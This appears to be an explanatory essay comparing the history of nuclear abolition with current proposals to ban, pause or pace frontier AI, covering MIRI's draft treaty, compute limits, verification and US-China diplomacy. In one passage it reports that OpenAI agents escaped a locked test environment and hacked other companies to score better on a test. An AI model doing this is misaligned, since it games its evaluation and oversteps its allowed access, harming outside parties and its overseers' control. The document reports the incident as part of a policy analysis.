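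There is no world government to abolish nuclear weapons on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Sears argues that two accounts of the danger compete within these powers. One is that the weapon threatens everyone, so the powers should control it together, and the other is that a rival threatens the nation, so the nation needs the weapon. Joint action fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. Three things affect which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of the domestic groups promoting each account, and leaders' beliefs about the threat.

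These roughly match the explanations based on distrust, domestic blocking and leadership, so Sears combines them instead of choosing one. His first case is the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". But the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. His other cases are the negotiations for the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

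Reykjavik fits the theory well. Reagan and Gorbachev both described nuclear weapons as a danger to everyone, but they failed to reach an agreement because each feared what the other might do before both had disarmed. The theory has more trouble explaining the 1990s. Rivalry among the great powers was unusually low, so fear of the shared danger should have had its best chance to prevail over fear of each other. Perhaps good relations also made nuclear war seem unlikely, so neither fear was strong enough to produce action. If so, abolition would require rivals to trust each other while still fearing the weapons, a combination that existed for at most a few years under Gorbachev.

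In another paper, Sears counts only China, Russia and the United States as able to threaten humanity's survival through nuclear war, climate change or AI. By that measure, agreement among those three governments would matter most, whereas Global Zero needed all nine nuclear-armed states to agree. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, extends Sears's work on the nuclear case and argues that the routines of deterrence give governments a feeling of security they are reluctant to lose. Lewis-Jones proposes "common security" among the great powers as a solution, but this would require much of the trust whose absence, according to the distrust explanation, caused abolition to fail.

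### Where the evidence cannot separate the explanations

Four countries have given up nuclear weapons, and none of them resembled the United States or Russia. With so few cases, several explanations can fit the same outcome, and the causes affect one another. A weapons industry that wants contracts has reason to emphasise foreign threats, and fear of those threats gives the government reason to fund the industry. When an official warns about Russia, an outsider can't easily tell whether the warning is motivated by the danger itself, by budget interests or by decades of habit.

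The record rules out the simplest versions of these explanations. Distrust alone does not explain the warheads the United States planned to keep after the Cold War, and lack of commitment alone does not explain Reykjavik, where committed leaders still failed to agree on zero. Absorption explains the slow pace of diplomacy better than it explains the decisions of the nuclear-armed states, which did not change when most other countries went ahead with the Prohibition Treaty. Domestic and allied resistance fits the widest range of cases, partly because the category is so broad that some group in it will oppose almost any proposal.

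Britain would be a better test of these explanations than any case so far. It has a mature weapons industry, a public attached to the bomb and a small arsenal, and it is arguably no more exposed to threats than many countries that have never built nuclear weapons. If it disarmed while Russia stayed armed, that would be strong evidence against the distrust explanation, whereas keeping its weapons after Russia disarmed would strongly support the explanations based on domestic interests and habit.

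## Proposals to ban or halt frontier AI

People who want to stop the most advanced AI disagree about whose consent they need first, as supporters of nuclear abolition did. One group has drafted a treaty that depends on the United States and China, while others want Britain or a coalition of smaller countries to begin without them. Most of these people want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, because they expect nobody could control it. They would restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to keep anyone from building superintelligence.

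### An agreement led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft agreement with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They doubt that developers will solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend, before a developer builds a superintelligence. They think a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt.

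They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer might need a couple of years. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership, with the United States and China in charge. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work.

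The main limits apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As an illustration, the last column of the table shows how long each amount would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their rated speed.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to 15 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24, new model | Report in advance and get approval | 15 days to 4 years |
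| Above 10^23, further training of an existing model | Prohibited | More than 5 months |
| Above 10^24, new model | Prohibited | More than 4 years |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the draft's upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

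To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the AI chips are. They would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistle-blowers, and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Someone secretly running 16 H100s could take about two weeks to pass the threshold for monitoring, but would need four years to reach the threshold for the outright ban.

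Better algorithms would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, if the hidden chips would take four years to train a model today, they could train an equally capable one in about eight weeks three years from now. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, a step Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea".

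They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistle-blowers and gather intelligence. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of a violation. The limits on research are probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a small team can work on an algorithm without a large data centre.

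For training runs that need approval, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and agree in writing. They could examine the code and data but not remove storage devices. The council would also approve challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspicious site. Because the council acts by consensus, Article III seems to let either government block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each side's right to use its own satellites and other intelligence.

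Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, which could include sabotage or force. Members would not have to prove the developer's intent, because under the draft any unauthorised development beyond its limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence.

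The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it might include:

- an alignment research field that has solved problems successfully for years
- a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a single cautious development project under global monitoring

Scher and colleagues do not specify the details. If lifting the halt required a council decision, either the United States or China could keep it in place.

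They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and computers. They answer that a few people controlling an aligned superintelligence would threaten freedom much more than such abuse. Critics might also worry about breakout, in which a country that kept its chips leaves the agreement and quickly starts a large training run. Destroying the chips might delay such a run by a decade or more, but people would then lose the AI they already use.

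A more immediate problem is that the 2025 draft may already be out of date. It concentrates on training, but it came with a warning that once someone had trained an AI able to automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run such systems. On 29 November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It called the extent of the speed-up "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). An agreement negotiated now would probably need more intrusive controls than the draft describes.

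Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows.

### Bans that other countries could begin

Des Browne, Britain's defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, proposes that Britain first prohibit the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. He makes the proposal in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. He points out that Britain held the first AI safety summit, in 2023, and that its AI Security Institute can test companies' models only with the companies' consent.

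Browne has also worked on nuclear disarmament. In 2008 he offered British help to work out how to verify the dismantling of warheads, and he later became vice-chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative and chaired the European Leadership Network. But as defence secretary he also argued in parliament for replacing the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles.

He argues that a ban is in every government's interest, because no state would want a technology that nobody can control. This argument could persuade only governments that share his view of the danger. A government that expected to control superintelligence, or feared that a rival would, might reach the opposite conclusion. A British ban would have some direct effect, since Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google could move the work abroad.

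ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, has tried to build support for such measures in parliament. *Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems* (Guardian, December 2025) reported that more than 100 members of both houses, including Browne, had backed the group's campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is less than a ban. The group's own plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), goes further and aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would license large training runs and forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from the computers they run on. An international treaty would follow.

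*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of countries that cannot win an AI race. The coalition could start without American or Chinese cooperation. Its members would renounce superintelligence and use trade restrictions to make staying outside more costly, until the superpowers had reason to join.

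Such a coalition could have more leverage over AI than the members of the nuclear prohibition treaty have over warheads. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. But Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for their defence, and it could retaliate against a coalition that cut off American companies. Countries without such industries could join more safely but would have much less to withhold.

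### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public appeal is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. According to the text in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports lifting the prohibition. It does not say which governments should act.

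The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed. So did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry also signed, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

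Bannon and Rice could sign the same text partly because it doesn't specify how anyone would detect that a company was getting close to superintelligence, who would enforce the ban, or what would count as a scientific consensus. Signing it therefore does not commit anyone to MIRI's compute limits or to Browne's plan for Britain to go first. The two conditions for lifting the ban are demanding, however, because the public could still refuse even if most researchers became convinced that superintelligence was safe.

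### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that rival states restrain one another without a ban. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence before it succeeds, because that control could let the rival dominate them. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

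The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference with training runs, and escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already in this position and should make it more stable. They suggest that the powers agree on the steps of escalation in advance and build data centres away from cities. They also want the powers to keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and to strengthen their own chip industries.

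They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. MIRI proposes verification to address that suspicion, though much of the verification system would have to be built first.

The threat of sabotage has its own difficulties. A government has to notice that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and improvements in algorithms are much harder to see than a new data centre. It also has to convince the rival that it would attack. China or the United States might doubt that the other would bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centre, particularly if the evidence was unclear. Even if the threat worked, it would have to keep working for as long as anyone could build superintelligence. MIRI also keeps sabotage as an option, but against states that break rules most of the world has accepted.

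### Plans to slow down or supervise development

Employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow AI development later. Their open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", urges the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company.

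A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

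OpenAI endorsed the letter, but expected the need for pacing to come "at some point in the future" (TheZvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter calls for tools to use if a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who want a ban and people who want to continue development for now could both sign it. Both groups could use the tools, since a ban would also require ways to measure and verify what companies are doing.

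Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants rules that would slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

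His outline for American legislation has five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
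- The government could block training that it judged too risky.

Amodei and MIRI both worry about AI that builds better AI. They disagree about whether developers know enough to continue safely, and about how to deal with China. MIRI would make China an equal partner. In September Amodei proposed coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls" that limit its access to advanced chips. He thinks democracies' lead over China gives them time to be careful. But Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a slowdown on those terms was meant to keep their country behind.

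*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. According to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that hurt start-ups.

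In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticised Amodei's September essay. Karpf wanted regulation and agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not want the industry to police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, so Karpf saw no reason to let its chief executive decide the pace.

The charge of self-interest has some force, because a large company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a small one. It applies less to the speed limits, which would bind the companies with the strongest models first. Amodei's November proposal to let the government block training would also take part of the decision away from companies, which is closer to what Karpf wanted. Both objections could be right whether or not the risks are real.

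On 30 November 2026, the day after receiving the AI Security Institute's letter, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four guardrails he wants. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

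Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The guardrails do not limit training or capability. His principle would seem to rule out superintelligence if nobody could build a controllable one, but he has not proposed a ban. He also reverses Browne's order by seeking international principles before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That spares Britain the disadvantages of acting alone, but lets other governments decide how quickly it acts.

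### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump has rejected the kind of agreement that MIRI and Browne want. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity.

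The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

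Xi's language is closer to Burnham's than to MIRI's. He has called for human control and cooperation, but neither he nor Trump has proposed a halt. When they met in Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed this from the Chinese side. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

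These measures could help each government avoid misreading an accident as an attack. They might also be the first stage of MIRI's plan, which begins with confidence-building. But they don't limit what either country may train, and the American government still wants to protect its lead.

The two governments use different names for the subject of their talks. After the September meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, while the Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). A few days later, on the day of the White House accord, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the official American term for AI (Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In official American usage, a treaty banning "superintelligence" would now appear to ban all AI, so its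 drafters would have to define the word or choose another.

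## What the nuclear record does and does not show about an AI ban

People on both sides of the AI ban debate cite nuclear weapons. Robichaud is hopeful because so few countries ever built them, while Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, conclude that the differences between the two technologies matter more than the similarities. Much depends on which part of the nuclear record they compare with AI, because efforts to stop new countries from getting the bomb went far better than efforts to disarm countries that already had it.

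### Giving up something nobody has yet

Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating weapons that their countries already had. A ban on superintelligence would forbid something that, as far as the public knows, nobody has built. This makes it more like the promise most NPT members made never to build nuclear weapons. Those countries had no arsenals to dismantle and no armed forces that relied on them.

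Many experts once doubted that countries would keep such a promise. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it was able to. From the 1950s onwards, about a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued the bomb. Most decided against it. Robichaud, in Asterisk, takes this as evidence that a powerful technology doesn't have to spread everywhere.

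The comparison has two weaknesses. First, most of the countries that renounced the bomb were giving up a chance to catch up, and many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, while the United States and China would be giving up a chance to be first, with no such protector. Second, the NPT could survive some failures, but a single superintelligence could kill everyone if supporters of an AI ban are right. Since 1974 North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons, which is far fewer countries than experts feared.

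*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for a ban on superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, praises the world's handling of nuclear weapons since 1945 and suggests that another eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. The nuclear record is weak evidence that a ban could prevent superintelligence for that long, because ten countries have built the bomb since 1945.

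Rivals have sometimes agreed not to build something that both wanted. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from placing nuclear weapons in space, and the ABM Treaty limited missile defences for thirty years. But at Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to halve their existing long-range weapons, then failed to reach a deal because they disagreed over a missile defence that nobody had built. Reagan could imagine it working as well as he hoped, and Gorbachev as well as he feared. Governments might find it just as hard to give up superintelligence while they can still imagine controlling it.

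The comparison with the NPT's non-nuclear members also becomes weaker as AI companies build stronger models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published charts of the company's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, from the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026), the charts include three unreleased models, and the newest, from November, scores well above Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI had disclosed an unreleased model two weeks earlier.

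A higher score doesn't make a model superintelligent. But outsiders learned of these models because the companies chose to reveal them, so negotiators can't assume that the best public model is the best one that exists. Governments have misjudged a rival's progress before. A 1949 American intelligence report predicted that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came a few months later.

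Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control or remove a system its owners already had, which would be closer to disarmament.

Acting early is politically harder, however. Governments proposed international control of atomic energy after seeing what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation of research, warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide what to do about them.

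Even an early ban would leave some countries ahead. MIRI's draft lets people keep their existing models, so the countries with the best models would keep an advantage. The NPT similarly let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and other members have complained about the inequality ever since. Resentment over AI might be milder, because companies can sell access to their models, whereas no nuclear power would sell its bombs.

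### The Baruch Plan

The closest nuclear precedent for a worldwide ban is the plan the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. It grew out of a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The group proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment.

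Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union already objected to accepting controls before the Americans destroyed their bombs. It also refused to give up its veto, because it expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it. The talks had still produced nothing when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) examines the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other dangerous technologies. It finds that radical proposals can win broad support when the danger is great enough, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". Robichaud adds that neither President Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate at the talks, later wrote that he was certain Stalin "would not have given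 up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

If Gromyko was right, no change to the plan would have saved it, and we could learn little from its failure about whether international control could work among governments that wanted it. The failure does suggest that a government's public support for control is poor evidence of what it intends. Xi Jinping and Andy Burnham have both called for humans to keep control of AI, but neither has yet had to give anything up for it.

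*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, finds that most researchers treat the plan as a warning, partly because the Soviet Union thought the Americans were trying to lock in their lead. Others want to revive Acheson and Lilienthal's idea of an international authority. In *Cold War to Code War*, the ban campaigners at ControlAI conclude that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so is in humanity's interest, and that AI proposals should make it easier for them to give it up.

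MIRI's draft avoids two of the Soviet objections, because the United States and China would stop training at the same time and each would have a veto over the agreement's decisions. But Baruch had opposed a veto with good reason, since a country caught cheating could use it to escape punishment. Amodei's proposal is closer to Baruch's on timing, because China would cooperate on safety while the United States protected its lead in chips.

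### Whether anyone would gain by cheating

Supporters of an AI ban think countries would have less reason to cheat on it than on nuclear abolition. A country that hid a few bombs after everyone else had disarmed would be very powerful, but one that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would die with everyone else. *If Anyone Builds It* concludes that governments that understood the danger would want to keep a treaty and help enforce it. But it accepts that a reckless government might cheat if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

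An example shows how much this depends on what leaders believe. Suppose a leader values controlling superintelligence at 100, a rival controlling it at −50, human extinction at −1,000 and a world without superintelligence at 0. The table multiplies these invented values by the chance of each outcome.

| Leader's estimate of the chance of extinction | Value of building it first | Value if a rival builds it first | Value if nobody builds it |
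|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | −98 | 0 |
| 10% | −10 | −145 | 0 |
| 95% | −945 | −953 | 0 |

At 5%, the leader would cheat even if the rival was certain to keep the treaty. At 10%, the leader would keep the treaty if the rival did, but would rather race than come second. At 95%, winning the race is hardly better than losing it, so fear of the rival gives the leader almost no reason to build.

The argument that nobody gains by cheating is therefore strongest when leaders are nearly certain of disaster. In this example, a leader who agreed with Scher and colleagues that a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt would still need good evidence that rivals had stopped.

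Experts disagree substantially about the danger of AI. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure. Trump, one of the leaders who would have to sign a ban, has repeatedly dismissed the danger.

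Reykjavik resembled the 10% case. Reagan and Gorbachev both said they preferred a world without nuclear weapons, but each worried about what the other would do while they disarmed. An AI ban may be easier in one respect, because a hidden bomb could protect its owner against another country's hidden bomb, while a superintelligence that its owner could not control would offer no such protection. This difference helps only if leaders believe they could not control a superintelligence, and companies are spending heavily on the assumption that it can be controlled.

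*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a coalition of frightened great powers could deter a leader who doubted the danger, and accepts that this might require military force. It cites the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Iran, Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons, so these attacks are weak evidence of how anyone would enforce an AI ban on the United States or China.

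### AI chips compared with uranium and plutonium

A leader willing to stop only if rivals also stopped would need a way to check that they had. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined three kinds of nuclear agreement: treaties to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on weapons, and bans on testing. The strongest widely used inspection system for each kind has had no known major failure.

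Inspectors working under weaker rules, the IAEA's basic agreements, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria because negotiators had designed those agreements to check declared sites. The Additional Protocol fixed much of this, but Baker points out that hardly any country has tried to build a bomb while subject to it. Its good record therefore partly reflects how rarely it has been tested.

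Baker thinks governments could verify limits on AI training that uses large numbers of specialised chips. Each chip would keep a tamper-evident log of its activity. Governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would check that the chips were there and that nobody had altered them. Companies would worry about spies, but nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar fears. Under New START, they counted a missile's warheads through a soft cover that hid their design.

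Baker calls this "qualified optimism". Someone would first have to develop secure ways to check chips at a reasonable cost, and governments would need to set up at least a limited inspection system that they could later expand.

The table compares what inspectors would have to track.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many countries have uranium, but enriching it takes specialised plants | A few companies make the most advanced chips |
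| Physical traces | Enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect | No obvious equivalent |
| Peaceful use | Ordinary power reactors do not need bomb-grade uranium | The same chips can train harmless and dangerous models |
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of highly enriched uranium for a bomb, which changes little | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Result of cheating | A limited number of bombs | A model that the owner can copy |

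The supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear material, but nuclear material is easier to control in almost every other respect. Klyman and Piliero stress the difficulty of separating peaceful uses of AI from dangerous ones. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors know what to look for. No similar line separates an AI that helps chemists design drugs from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. A limit on the total amount of training would avoid this problem, because inspectors would not have to judge what a model was for, but it would also stop useful models.

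Inspectors' findings may be hard to share, as a recent review of an AI company shows. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

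An assessment like this can reassure people who trust METR, but a treaty between the United States and China would have to convince governments that trust neither METR nor each other. A warhead inspector can count objects under a cover without learning how they work, whereas an inspector looking for a forbidden training method would have to examine what the company wanted to keep secret. Baker could not say whether anyone would find a way around this problem.

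### What a fixed limit on compute would allow

Even perfect tracking of chips would not keep a limit on training compute effective, because better algorithms get more from the same chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They used the results of 179 models on 38 tests to give each model a capability score *C*, and related it to training compute *F* by

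*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

If a treaty prohibited training above 10^24 operations, as MIRI's draft does for new models, and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, then after two years developers could get 36 times as much from the same number of operations.

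| Years after the limit begins | What 10^24 operations would be worth with today's algorithms | Limit needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

By the third year, the limit would have to be below 10^22 operations, the level under which MIRI's draft requires no approval. The nuclear equivalent would be a bomb that needs 25 kg of uranium today needing only 0.7 kg in two years.

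The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to calculate *k* for only three families of models, and their results ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement per year. The two-year figure could therefore be anything from 1 to 2,500. The threefold annual rate that MIRI uses would give 9. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

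All these rates come from a period when researchers could publish freely and had more chips every year. A treaty that restricted both research and large experiments, as MIRI's draft does, would probably slow the improvement.

Recent disclosures suggest that limits on training compute already need to be lower than many people assumed. Kaplan said that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. At the chip speed and price in MIRI's draft, 10^26 operations would take about 6,400 H100 chips running for a year, and the chips would cost roughly $200 million, which many governments could afford. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer could get the same result with 10^24 operations after about two years and seven months.

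The day after Kaplan's article appeared, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have needed more compute. He added that the effect on a treaty depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nobody knows how much they require, which is a reason to set a low compute limit, but a low limit would also cover more harmless work.

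When Anthropic supported a California safety law in 2025, it described 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Arms control treaties could set one number and keep it for a decade, but an AI treaty would need a quick way to lower its limits. If every change needed the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, either could let the treaty become useless by refusing.

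### Companies, customers and copied models

Governments own the world's nuclear arsenals, while companies build most of the world's advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies worldwide in 2023 and two from governments. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, says that international organisations are poorly suited to dealing directly with private firms. It also says there is no political will to create an AI agency as elaborate as the IAEA.

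Private ownership could also make a ban easier. A government can forbid a company to do something without giving up a weapon of its own, and no company has an army. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. The main difficulty may be that governments increasingly regard these companies as national assets, as Trump does when he opposes limits that might make the United States lose its lead.

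The commercial value of AI is a more serious difference. Nuclear disarmament would save governments money, whereas an AI ban would deprive companies of future income and the public of any benefits from better models. MIRI's draft reduces these losses by exempting existing models and specialised systems, much as the NPT protects civilian nuclear power. Robichaud warns that the NPT's protection lets a country come within "a screw's turn" of a bomb without breaking the rules. Permitted AI work could likewise maintain the chips and skills needed for a forbidden project.

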